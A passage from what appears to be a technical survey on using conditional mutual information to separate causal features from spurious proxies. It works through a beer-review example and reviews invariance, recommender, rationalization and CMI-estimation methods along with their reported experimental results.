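where aₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action. The agent chooses its action using all the coordinates, so the action is a collider, and conditioning on it alone would open paths between them. Adding the coordinate's own previous value closes those paths. The full guarantee requires conditioning on the entire history of the episode, but in their tests agents learned faster when the method used only the latest step than when it used two or three.

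Averaged over all tasks, agents trained with CMID earned 77% more reward immediately after the correlation changed than those trained with the same algorithm without it. Training took 67% longer. In principle, CMID can only separate features that vary within an episode. If a coordinate never changes during an episode, its previous value already determines it, so its CMI is zero even if it mixes the pole's length with its colour.

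### When the data record the confounder

In an earlier section, the taste comments kept a positive CMI because annotators based one label in five on the brand. Suppose the data record the brand, U. Once we know the brand and the comments on smell, the taste comments add no information about the label, so I(Y; T | C, U) = 0.

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, study this situation in recommender systems. The input is an item such as a song, the outcome is whether the user engages with it, and the confounder is the user's recorded history and preferences. The existing system chooses what to show each user, so irrelevant properties of the songs become correlated with the users. Their objective is to maximise

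J = I(Z; Y | U) − λ I(Z; U).

The first term rewards information about the outcome that the confounder does not already provide, and the second penalises information about the confounder. In the beer example, in bits:

| Comments kept | Information about the label, given the brand | Information about the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.139 | 0.531 |
| Taste | 0 | 0.531 |
| Both | 0.139 | 0.742 |
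| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Adding the taste comments to the smell comments leaves the first term unchanged and raises the second by I(T; U | C) = 0.211 bits, so keeping smell alone is better than keeping both for every positive λ. Felekis and colleagues prove this in general by applying the chain rule to each term. They assume that the non-causal part of the input adds no information about the outcome once the causal part and the confounder are known, but does add information about the confounder.

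The penalty also applies to the cause, because the comments on smell reveal the brand too. If λ exceeds 0.139/0.531, or about 0.26, the best choice in the table is to keep nothing. Felekis and colleagues prove that the full causal part is optimal below some critical weight, but that weight depends on quantities that are unknown in real data.

The penalty would not help a perfect predictor that is given the confounder, because the non-causal part would add nothing to its predictions. The benefit must come from imperfect training, in which a model may use the taste comments as a substitute for the brand.

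The evidence for such a benefit is unusually direct. KuaiRand, a dataset from a video platform, contains about 1.4 million interactions with videos that an algorithm chose and 1.2 million with videos shown at random to the same users. Felekis and colleagues trained on the algorithm's choices and tested on both. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a video the user clicked above one the user did not. With λ = 0.3, the AUC fell from 0.757 to 0.751 on the algorithm's choices but rose from 0.645 to 0.658 on the random videos, averaged over 500 runs.

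Felekis and colleagues also ran a two-week trial with millions of users of Spotify, the music service where most of the team works. The new version of a playlist model increased tracks streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skipped tracks by 0.61%. All three changes were statistically significant. The trial shows that the penalty helped this product, but it cannot confirm the causal explanation because, as they acknowledge, they cannot verify their two assumptions on real data.

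### When the data come from several environments

Without a recorded attribute or confounder, we may still know which environment each example came from. We return to the badge with 10% errors, an effect of the label that CMI could not distinguish from the comments on smell. We now add a second website that has as many reviews as the first but awards badges at random. From here on, E is the website and all values are in bits.

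| Features kept | Information about the label | Information between label and website, given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on smell | 0.531 | 0 |
| Badge | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| Both | 0.575 | 0.062 |

Maximising mutual information on the combined data would select both features. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds the constraint I(Y; E | Z) = 0, which requires the label Y to be independent of the environment E given the selected text Z. Only the comments on smell both satisfy this constraint and are informative about the label.

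Chang and colleagues show that it is enough for the second website to differ in how often the cause occurs, even if the badge is equally accurate on both. If the share of good comments on smell rises from 50% to 60%, the share of good labels among beers with a badge rises from 90% to 92.6%, while the share among beers with good comments stays at 90%. But with equal numbers of reviews from the two websites, I(Y; E | badge) is only 0.0017 bits, so detecting it would take a lot of data.

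To enforce the constraint, Chang and colleagues add a second predictor to the rationale extraction design. Both predictors receive the selected words, but only the second also receives the environment. If both are perfect, their cross-entropies are H(Y | Z) and H(Y | Z, E), and the difference is I(Y; E | Z). They train the selector to reduce both the first predictor's loss and the gap between the two losses.

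They tested this on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. They split the reviews into two environments and inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence as a proxy. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. The original design selected the planted punctuation in 78% of test reviews and predicted 72.3% of the labels correctly. The new method never selected the punctuation and predicted 87.1% of the labels correctly.

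On beer reviews, with 20 words selected, the F1 score rose from 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance, from 34.3 to 42.6 for aroma and from 21.6 to 48.0 for palate. These environments are harder to justify because Chang and colleagues assigned each review by how well its other ratings predicted the rating used as the label, so the label helped determine the environment. In the basic beer example, suppose one environment contained every review whose label agreed with the comments on taste, and the other contained the rest. Among reviews with good comments on smell, 98% of labels would be good in the first environment and 66% in the second, so the true cause would violate the constraint. The actual split was less extreme, since both training environments came from the more predictable half of the reviews, and the results suggest that the violation did little harm.

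A proxy can also satisfy the constraint, because comparing environments reveals only the correlations that differ between them. If smell and taste are related to the brand in the same way on both websites, and the mix of brands is the same, then I(Y; E | T) = 0 for the comments on taste. The objective still scores the comments on smell higher, because they are more informative, but it gives no reason to drop the taste comments if there is room for both.

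### When an invariant predictor is the best one

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, propose the same objective for features of any kind and call its solution the maximal invariant predictor. They ask when this predictor has the lowest worst-case loss across all possible environments. Their main condition is that every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond the invariant features. They also assume that one invariant feature contains all the others.

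They illustrate the condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the same light and wind in a studio, with the same dog in front of a blank screen. The background would then be uninformative, so a model that relies on it could fail. But if every photograph the model will see shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps, and ignoring it is a mistake. In the beer example, the website with random badges corresponds to the studio. If every website awarded badges with 10% errors, ignoring the badges would raise the loss on every website.

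The constraint also assumes that the causes determine the label in the same way in every environment. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, relax this assumption for data that change over time by letting the relationship between causes and label drift. They use CMI-based losses to keep the causal coordinates of each class similar within and across periods. In one of their examples, a traffic camera's daytime images usually contain cars and its night-time images usually do not, so a model can learn to detect daylight instead of cars.

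### Choosing the condition from the data

All these methods require knowing the graph. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, compare three common graphs and find that the stable features satisfy I(Y; E | Z) = 0 in all of them. But this condition isn't a safe default when the label causes the input, because their version of that graph has no arrow from the environment to the label. The bars at the start of this section differ in how often beer spoils, so the condition fails there.

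They also find that ordinary training, without a constraint, is enough to learn the right features if the stable features are fully informative and the features stay within a bounded range. In the other two graphs, stable and spurious features are independent given the label within each environment. Salaudeen and Koyejo therefore train two sets of coordinates to be independent in this way, which does not require recording the spurious feature. This condition treats both sets alike, so the method uses the environments to tell which set is stable and which is spurious. The stable set feeds a predictor that all environments share, and the spurious set feeds predictions specific to each environment.

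Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the graph during training. Their method, SaCRL, considers three graphs, each with its own condition:

- if the label causes the input, I(Z; E | Y) = 0;
- if the input causes the label and a hidden confounder affects the input, I(Y; E | Z) = 0;
- if a hidden confounder also affects the label directly, I(Z; E) = 0.

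A kernel measure gives the violation of each condition, V₁, V₂ and V₃. The training loss combines the prediction error in the worst environments with a smooth version of the smallest violation,

−(1/β) log Σ exp(−β Vₖ).

When β is small, all three conditions influence training. As β grows, the least violated one dominates. This should be the correct condition, because a representation can satisfy it and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information. The method identified the correct graph in at least 95% of runs on synthetic data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published causal networks.

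Behnam and Wang then used Coloured MNIST, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. Colour matched the class in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives average test accuracies and standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Condition it enforces | Accuracy with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
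| Invariant risk minimisation | I(Y; E given Z) = 0 | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE | I(Z; E given Y) = 0 | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | Chosen during training | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

Behnam and Wang regard the first graph as correct because the class determines the colour. They report that SaCRL selected it in 92% of runs, a figure that must come from more than the five runs used to measure the accuracies. SaCRL's accuracy of 45.2% is 18 points higher than that of ordinary training, but it is still below chance. With two classes of about equal size, a model that ignored the image would be right about half the time, so SaCRL still relied on colour. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment, which is not possible when the new environment is unknown.

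They attribute the poor result of invariant risk minimisation to the method enforcing the condition for the wrong graph. The table is weak evidence for this. The 6-point gap between invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training is smaller than either standard deviation, and CIRCE, which enforces the condition they consider correct, did worst. A model that used only colour would score 10%.

The dataset is also a poor test of the choice between conditions. Both training environments contain the same mix of digits, so a digit's shape satisfies all three conditions. Colour violates the first two by 0.014 bits each, but satisfies the third because about half the images in each environment are red. Colour also provides 0.39 bits about the class in the training data, so a penalty has to be very strong to stop a model from using it. This may explain why CIRCE relied on colour even with the supposedly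 correct condition, although kernel penalties use a different scale.

SaCRL also had the highest average accuracy on three benchmarks of photographs and drawings, beating the best alternative by 2.1 to 4.2 points. In these tests, the image network was fixed and only the layers after it were trained. On one of the benchmarks, PACS, all three conditions were rejected, so the selected graph was at best the closest match. The advantage disappeared when Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs. SaCRL then scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimisation.

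## When learned features are noisy, mixed or duplicated

Theorem 1 requires the kept part to contain the label's direct causes, but a network has only coordinates computed from the input. The coordinate closest to the cause may sometimes be wrong, share its information with other coordinates, or have an exact copy. Any of these can give a proxy a positive CMI or a cause a CMI of zero. The examples below use the basic beer reviews, where the comments on smell, C, are the only cause of the label and the comments on taste, T, are a proxy.

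### A noisy reading of the cause

Suppose a network summarises the comments on smell in a binary coordinate, Z, which is wrong 10% of the time, independently of everything else. Z is an effect of C and does not lie on the path T ← U → C → Y, so knowing Z can't block that path. Among reviews where Z is good, the label is good in 88% of those that praise the taste but in only 63% of the others, because bad comments on taste make it more likely that Z is wrong. The taste comments therefore carry 0.050 bits of information about the label given Z, while Z carries 0.172 bits given the taste comments.

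| Error rate of the reading | CMI of taste given the reading, in bits | CMI of the reading given taste, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.309 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.236 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.172 |
| 18% | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 25% | 0.138 | 0.058 |

The proxy scores higher than the network's reading of the cause when that reading has an error rate above 18%. The comments on taste disagree with those on smell in 18% of reviews, so they are a reading of C with 18% error, and by the ranking identity the more accurate reading gets the higher CMI. If the network also misreads the taste comments 10% of the time, the crossover moves to 24.4%. The ranking therefore depends on how accurately the network reads the cause compared with the proxy, which is a problem when the proxy is easier to learn, such as a snowy background in photos of wolves.

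As the reading's error rate approaches 50%, the CMI of the taste comments rises to 0.198 bits, the same as without conditioning. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) describes the same pattern in a linear model, where a partial correlation that is zero without measurement error rises steadily as the error in the conditioning variable grows.

Statisticians call this problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling only for people's ratings of how hot the day felt leaves a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. The false association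 persisted in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

The ratings in this example have a reliability of 0.4, so 40% of their variance comes from the true temperature. By the same definition, a reading of C with 10% error has a reliability of 0.64. Westfall and Yarkoni find that false positives are typically most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. They are less common outside that range because nothing is detectable with a very unreliable measure, while the control works with a very reliable one.

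More data makes the problem worse. The 0.050 bits are a property of the true distribution, so a larger sample only makes us more certain that the value is positive. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, correlations of just 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate is 25% instead of the intended 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%.

The error can also hide a real causal relationship. Geneticists sometimes test whether gene A regulates gene B by checking whether a DNA variant that affects A is independent of B given A's activity. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* (2016) reports simulations in which the test rejected true regulation because the variant and B were still dependent given the noisy measurement of A, even when the measurement error was only 10%.

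Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true quantity as a hidden variable and estimate the noise from how closely several measurements of it agree. They applied one to data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, both meant to measure the same traits of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Ordinary regression suggested that the two versions of each trait made separate contributions to many of 60 kinds of behaviour, but the structural model almost never did. When each trait has been measured only once, they advise repeating the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

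*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) applies a similar approach to tests of conditional independence. Its correction assumes a maximum amount of noise and returns "unknown" when that much noise makes the result uncertain. In simulations with 10,000 samples, the correction greatly reduced the number of false dependences, but the number of unknowns rose with the measurement error.

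These corrections are harder to apply to a network, whose errors may be neither linear nor independent. Even when errors are independent, with a 10% error rate for each reading, conditioning on a second reading of C lowers the CMI of the taste comments only from 0.050 to 0.037 bits. Most of the remaining CMI comes from the 18% of reviews in which the two readings disagree. In those reviews, the taste comments are as informative as if we had no reading at all. Two networks trained on the same reviews would probably share some mistakes, so adding a second network's reading would help even less.

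Selecting words avoids part of the problem because the kept part contains the comments themselves, but the predictor can still misinterpret them. If it misinterprets the comments on smell in one review out of ten, adding the taste comments to its input improves its predictions, so the minimised form favours selecting them too.

### Coordinates that mix features

The test can fail even when a representation preserves all the information in the input. Suppose a network replaces C with C XOR T, which is 1 when the comments on smell and taste disagree, and leaves T unchanged. We can recover C by combining the two coordinates, so together they still carry 0.531 bits about the label, but the values for the individual coordinates change. The table also includes the sum and difference of C and T, a mixture like the one in the background section. All values are in bits.

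| Coordinates | First alone | Second alone | First given second | Second given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and T | 0.531 | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| C XOR T, and T | 0 | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0.531 |
| C + T, and C − T | 0.435 | 0.096 | 0.435 | 0.096 |

In the second row, the comments on taste have the higher CMI, even though the comments and the way annotators label the reviews are unchanged. Like the record of reversed entries in the beer database, T is now needed to decode the other coordinate. A method that discards coordinates with a CMI of zero would keep every coordinate in both of the last two rows.

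The left-out part can be mixed without affecting the test. If the kept part is C and the left-out part is C XOR T, then given C, the left-out part and T determine each other, so the CMI of the left-out part is still zero. But the kept part has to contain the cause without the proxy. Methods that score each coordinate given all the others, such as Yin and colleagues' method, therefore require a network that has already separated the features.

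Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, look for a way to check this without labelled features. They call a representation disentangled if its coordinates correspond to features that generate the input and do not causally affect one another. The features may still be correlated through a common cause, as smell and taste are through the brand. Mixed coordinates fail this definition because rewriting the comments on taste would change C XOR T as well as T.

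The definition concerns interventions, so we cannot check it directly from observed data. But Wang and Jordan prove that disentangled coordinates must have independent support: the set of values one coordinate can take doesn't depend on the values of the others. The proof assumes that every value of each coordinate remains possible whatever value the common cause takes. In a scatter plot of two coordinates, the points then fill a rectangle, even if most of them lie near a diagonal.

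They turn this into a score that is lower when the support is closer to independent. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the true features (shape, scale and orientation) scored 0.13 when they were uncorrelated and 0.14 in a highly correlated subset. Nonlinear mixtures of the same features scored 0.27 even though their correlations were low, so a penalty on correlation would have favoured the wrong representation.

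Independent support rules out the sum and difference of C and T. If the sum is 2, both sets of comments are good, so the difference can only be 0. But the XOR coordinates, C XOR T and T, satisfy the condition because all four combinations of their values occur. Wang and Jordan present independent support as a necessary condition that may not be sufficient, and this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

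### Two copies of a cause

Suppose a network stores the comments on smell in two identical coordinates, C₁ and C₂. Then

I(Y; C₁ | C₂) = I(Y; C₂ | C₁) = 0,

although the two together carry 0.531 bits. If we score every coordinate given all the others and discard all the zeros at once, we lose the cause entirely. The shrinking pass described earlier avoids this by removing one coordinate at a time. After it removes C₁, the CMI of C₂ rises and C₂ stays.

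Copies also affect the maximised form. If the selector can keep only one copy of the cause, the other stays in the left-out part, so the score is zero, the same as for the proxy or noise. Selecting the cause improves the score only when there is room for both copies.

The assumed intersection property fails here. Under this property, if A is uninformative about Y given B, and B is uninformative about Y given A, then A and B together are uninformative about Y. The two fair coins from the background section instead violate the composition property, under which features that are uninformative alone are also uninformative together. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) shows that, in a standard form, each property is the converse of the other. The growing pass needs composition to find the Markov boundary, and intersection ensures that this boundary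 is unique.

*Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) states a theorem that the Markov boundary is unique under faithfulness and without hidden common causes. With two copies of the cause, {C₁} and {C₂} are both Markov boundaries, and either copy would do. But features can also be interchangeable for prediction without being copies, and then the choice between them can matter.

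For example, suppose the comments on smell and taste can each be bad, good or excellent. If one is bad, so is the other. Otherwise, each is independently good or excellent. The annotators read only the comments on smell, and their label depends only on whether those comments are bad. Once either set of comments is known, the other adds no information about the label, so {smell} and {taste} are both Markov boundaries, although only smell is a cause of the label. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) calls this equivalent information and notes that it can also hold between groups of features. In one of its examples, a pair of features is equivalent to a single other feature, and the label has four Markov boundaries.

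Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, give a similar example with genes. Two of their boundaries are identical except that one includes a gene that causes the disease and the other includes a confounded gene in its place. An algorithm that returns a single boundary may therefore miss the causal gene.

Their algorithm, TIE*, searches for all the boundaries by finding one, deleting some of its features from the data, searching again, and accepting the new set if it predicts equally well. It found all 72 boundaries in artificial data. They also tested it on simulated data that closely imitated real gene measurements. There it found fewer non-reducible sets (those that contained none of its other sets) as the sample grew, but the number stayed between 53 and 279 for samples of 4,500 to 30,000. This suggests that small samples,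 which some researchers had blamed for the multiplicity, are only part of the explanation.

A simpler check for a unique Markov boundary is whether the features with positive CMI given all the others form a boundary by themselves. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls these features strongly relevant and shows that every Markov boundary contains them. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that the boundary is unique exactly when the features common to all boundaries form a boundary by themselves. With two copies of the cause, no feature is strongly relevant, and the empty set leaves 0.531 bits unexplained, so there must be more than one boundary. The check can detect multiple boundaries, but choosing between smell and taste in the three-level example would still take outside knowledge or an intervention.

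### Causes and proxies that rarely disagree

Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, relates this ambiguity to the combinations of values that occur in the data. In one of his examples, A is either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus a small error, so the two always have the same sign. The outcome depends only on the sign of B, plus noise. Once either variable is known, the other adds no information about the outcome, and the data fit both A → B → outcome and B ← A → outcome. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from such data.

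He proves that for continuous densities the intersection property is guaranteed exactly when the combinations of A and B that occur form a single connected group. Two regions are connected if they share a value of A or a value of B, directly or through other regions. In the binary beer example, reviews that praise both smell and taste share no value with reviews that criticise both. If no other reviews exist, the two groups are separate and C and T can't be distinguished. Even one kind of disagreement, such as good smell with bad taste, connects the two groups.

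The guarantee holds no matter how rarely smell and taste disagree, but when disagreements are rare, the evidence depends on very few reviews. In the earlier variant where smell and taste each match the brand with probability 0.995, they disagree in about 10 of every 1,000 reviews, and in one of those 10 the annotator's random error makes the label match the taste.

Rare disagreements are especially harmful when the reading is noisy. Suppose the network misreads the comments on smell 10% of the time in that variant. The reading then disagrees with the taste comments in about 108 of every 1,000 reviews. Misreadings cause 92% of these disagreements, so the label matches the taste comments in 83% of all the disagreements. The taste comments keep 0.189 bits of information about the label given the reading, while the reading keeps only 0.003 bits given the taste comments, so the test points clearly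 to the wrong feature.

Wang and Jordan propose a causal measure of a feature that does not shrink when disagreements become rare. They ask how likely it is that turning the feature on would turn the label on and that turning it off would turn the label off. This probability is at least

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)),

where "do" means that we set the feature rather than observe it. In the beer example, this lower bound is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for good comments on smell and zero for comments on taste, however strongly the two are correlated.

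To estimate such a quantity without an experiment, we need data on the combinations that an intervention would create. Image datasets rarely contain these, because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that most combinations of pixel values never occur. Many functions therefore fit the data equally well and differ only on images outside it. For instance, if T always equals C in the training data, we can add any multiple of C − T to a predictor without changing its output on that data.

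Wang and Jordan therefore assume that a hidden common cause produces the correlations between parts of the input, and they impose three conditions:

- we can infer the common cause from the input (pinpointability);
- given the common cause, the parts of the input that the representation uses can still take all their usual values (positivity, or overlap);
- every combination of values of those parts can occur in the data (observability).

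In the beer example, the brand is the common cause. Positivity holds because even a reputable brand gets bad comments on smell 10% of the time. Pinpointability fails because two binary comments are not enough to infer the brand. A longer review covering many aspects of the beer might reveal the brand.

Wang and Jordan's method, CAUSAL-REP, first infers the common cause with a statistical model of the inputs. It then searches for features with a high lower bound and penalises those that the common cause predicts too well. If a cause and a proxy are perfectly correlated, both violate positivity and the method excludes both. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that it can also miss genuine causes that drive the correlations between pixels, such as texture.

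The CAUSAL-REP experiments on CelebA used samples of 5,000 photographs in which the target attribute was strongly correlated with another attribute. In five of seven tests, the correlation was about 0.8 in the training data and about −0.8 in the test data. CAUSAL-REP was between 52.1% and 59.4% accurate, only 1.3 to 3.2 points better than an ordinary network, and the results varied by several points.

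In the other two tests, the target was a goatee or a moustache and the spurious attribute was being male. In the selected photographs, only men had either, which violates positivity. CAUSAL-REP's advantage over the ordinary network was larger here, at 16 and 23 points, but the correlation nearly vanished in testing instead of reversing. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without using the labels, had higher average accuracy than CAUSAL-REP in both tests, though its results varied widely. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for the method and does not show how much the violation matters.

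### When every feature is a proxy

Sometimes every measurement of a cause is too inaccurate to treat as the cause itself. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) consider the case where all the label's direct causes and effects are hidden and the data contain only their proxies. They try to make the CMI I(Y; E | X) small, where X is the set of features the model uses and E is the environment. They call this quantity context sensitivity. The invariance methods in the previous section try to hold the same quantity at zero.

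Two pairs of websites from that section show how proxies can help or harm. The websites in the section's first pair differ in their share of positive comments on smell. In the other pair, one website awards badges at random. The table gives the conditional mutual information, in bits, between the label and the website given what the model receives.

| What the model receives | When the websites differ in the comments on smell | When the websites differ in the badges |
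|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.045 | 0 |
| A record of that variable with 10% errors | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| The variable itself | 0 | 0.147 |

The comments on smell are in the middle of the chain from the website to the label, so conditioning on even a noisy record of them partly blocks that path. The badge is a collider between the website and the label, so conditioning on a noisy record of it partly opens a path between them. A strict invariance test would reject the noisy record of the comments because 0.012 is not zero, even though including it makes the model more stable.

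Mazaheri and colleagues prove a simple version of this for records that either preserve a hidden variable exactly or are blank. If the hidden variable lies on a chain between the environment and the label, the remaining context sensitivity is proportional to the chance that all its records are blank. If the hidden variable is a collider, its records add context sensitivity in proportion to the chance that at least one is not blank. Proxies of the chain variable are good, proxies of the collider are bad, and proxies that reflect both are ambiguous.

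One method separates good proxies from bad ones by testing which proxies depend on one another among examples with the same label. Given the label, its hidden effects are independent of one another and of the hidden causes, but the causes may depend on one another because the label is a collider between them. So if two proxies have positive CMI given the label, either they share a hidden parent or both reflect causes. The method starts with a few proxies known to be good or bad and marks them accordingly. It then gives the same mark to every proxy that depends on them given the label, and classifies any proxy with both marks as ambiguous.

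This procedure needs enough known proxies to cover the relevant hidden variables. It also assumes that no arrows connect the hidden variables, except through the label, and that none connect the proxies. In the beer example, the brand directly affects the comments on both smell and taste, and a similar connection between two hidden variables could make the procedure give wrong results.

Causal information splitting aims to extract the useful information in an ambiguous proxy. Among examples with the same label, a good proxy is independent of the hidden variables behind the bad ones, so any information the ambiguous proxy has about the good proxy within this group must come from the ambiguous proxy's good component. Mazaheri and colleagues define an isolation function as the simplest function of the ambiguous proxy that preserves all this information.

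In practice, an auxiliary prediction task approximates the isolation function. For each value of the label, a model is trained on the examples with that label to predict the good proxy from the ambiguous one. Because the label of a new case is unknown, the final model receives the predictions of all the auxiliary models, along with the good proxy.

Adding the exact isolation functions provably does not increase context sensitivity. It also makes the features more informative about the label if the functions carry more information about the good proxy within groups that share a label than in the data as a whole. The proof requires the ambiguous proxy to be separable, meaning that we could recover its good and bad components if we knew how they were combined. Without separability, some unstable information may enter the features. The proof does not cover the approximation by auxiliary models,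 but in simulations a model using it did almost as well as one that received the good component directly.

They then predicted whether people in nine US states earned more than $50,000 a year, training on census data from 2019 and testing on data from 2021. They used education as the stable feature. The ambiguous features were commuting time, which changed as more people worked from home, and enrolment in Medicaid or similar public health insurance, which changed because Medicaid kept people enrolled during the pandemic. Two auxiliary models predicted education from these two features, one among people with high incomes and the other among people with low incomes. The table gives average accuracies over ten test splits.

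| State | All three features | Education and auxiliary predictions | Education only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 71.2% | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| Florida | 68.3% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Georgia | 68.9% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Illinois | 66.2% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| New York | 70.7% | 70.2% | 68.7% |
| North Carolina | 69.1% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Ohio | 68.9% | 70.3% | 69.6% |
| Pennsylvania | 67.2% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
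| Texas | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Average | 68.8% | 69.8% | 69.2% |

The auxiliary predictions gave the highest average, but they were the sole best choice only in Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and tied for best in Texas. Their main advantage was consistency, as they were never more than 0.7 points below the best choice in any state. Using all three features fell 2.7 points short of the best choice in Illinois, and using education alone fell 2 points short in California and New York. Mazaheri and colleagues chose a small set of features, two of them strongly affected by the pandemic, to make the differences starker, so the average gain of one point over using all three may be smaller in ordinary applications.

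## Estimating conditional mutual information from samples

In the examples so far, we computed CMI from known probabilities, but with real data we have to estimate it from a sample. Some estimators measure the dependence between the label and a feature among data points with similar values of the conditioning features. Others use the chain rule, I(Y; A | B) = I(Y; A, B) − I(Y; B), estimating both terms on the right and subtracting the second from the first.

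| Family | Suitable data | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Variables with few values | Direct |
| Nearest neighbours | A few continuous variables | Direct |
| Trained predictors | Any input, with a label to predict | Difference between two losses |
| Neural bounds | Any input, including images and text | Usually a difference between two estimates |
| Flows and copulas | Continuous variables | Usually a difference between two estimates |

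### Counting

The counting estimator replaces each probability in the definition with a proportion of the sample. For I(Y; A | B), we group the examples by the value of B, compute the mutual information between Y and A from the counts in each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its size.

The estimate is usually too high when Y and A are independent given B. Sample counts rarely match conditional independence exactly, and a chance imbalance in either direction raises the estimate because mutual information is never negative. The general reason for such errors is that mutual information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so unbiased estimates of the probabilities still lead to a biased estimate of the information (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*).

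For a binary label and feature that are independent, a group of n examples gives about 1/(2n ln 2) bits on average. The group's weight is n/N, where N is the size of the whole sample, so it adds about 1/(2N ln 2) bits to the total, however large it is. With k binary conditioning features there are 2^k groups, and the average estimate is about

2^k / (2N ln 2) bits.

The table shows the results of this formula for 10,000 reviews. The last column gives the average estimate when all the variables are independent fair coins, calculated from the distribution of the counts.

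| Conditioning features (k) | Reviews per group | Formula, in bits | Average estimate, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 313 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 75.6 | 0.002 |

With ten conditioning features, a useless feature therefore scores higher than 0.050 bits, which is what the comments on taste still scored in the previous section when the network misread the comments on smell 10% of the time.

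The formula is only approximate when groups are small. With 20 features it gives a value above 1 bit, which is impossible for the CMI of a binary label. Almost every occupied group then contains a single review, which cannot show any relationship between Y and A. Counting therefore misses real information instead of reporting information that isn't there. Even for an exact copy of the label, whose true CMI is 1 bit, the estimate would be only about 0.005 bits.

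As long as each group still contains many samples, we can estimate the bias from the data. The bias is proportional to 1/N, so halving the sample doubles it. If the estimate is 0.059 bits on the whole sample and averages 0.068 bits on two halves, the bias on the whole sample is about 0.009 bits, and the corrected estimate is 0.050 bits.

### Nearest neighbours

Continuous variables rarely repeat a value exactly, so there are no groups of examples with identical values to count. Nearest-neighbour estimators instead use the examples closest to each point. Kraskov and colleagues introduced the best-known version for mutual information in 2004, and Frenzel and Pompe extended it to CMI in 2007.

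For each example, the estimator finds the distance to, say, its fifth nearest neighbour in Y, A and B together. It then counts the examples within that distance on B alone, on B and Y, and on B and A. Suppose the counts are 100, 20 and 10. If Y and A were independent given B, we would expect 20 × 10 / 100 = 2 examples to be close on all three variables. There are five, so the estimate from this example is log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.3 bits. The estimator averages these values over the sample, with a correction for small counts. It handles conditioning directly and needs no training.

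The nearest-neighbour estimator assumes that the density is constant within each neighbourhood. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*, show how this assumption fails near the edge of the data. In one test, the points formed two rings around a centre, and Y was each point's distance from the centre plus noise. The estimator consistently underestimated the information when it was given each point's two coordinates, but it was the most accurate of the methods compared when it was given the distance, even though the coordinates and the distance contain the same information about Y.

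High dimensions cause a more serious problem. Abdelaleem and colleagues reason that if each variable's range is ten times the size of the smallest detail that matters, every added dimension multiplies the required sample size by ten. They report that traditional estimators often fail above about ten dimensions.

Yang and colleagues therefore compress each feature before looking for neighbours. A separate network reduces each feature, such as a long time series, to a few numbers, and a shared network predicts the label from them. They prove that improving this prediction lowers an upper bound on the error due to compression. Compression cannot increase I(Y; A), but it can raise or lower I(Y; A | B). Losing information from B may leave more for A to add, as in the noisy-reading example.

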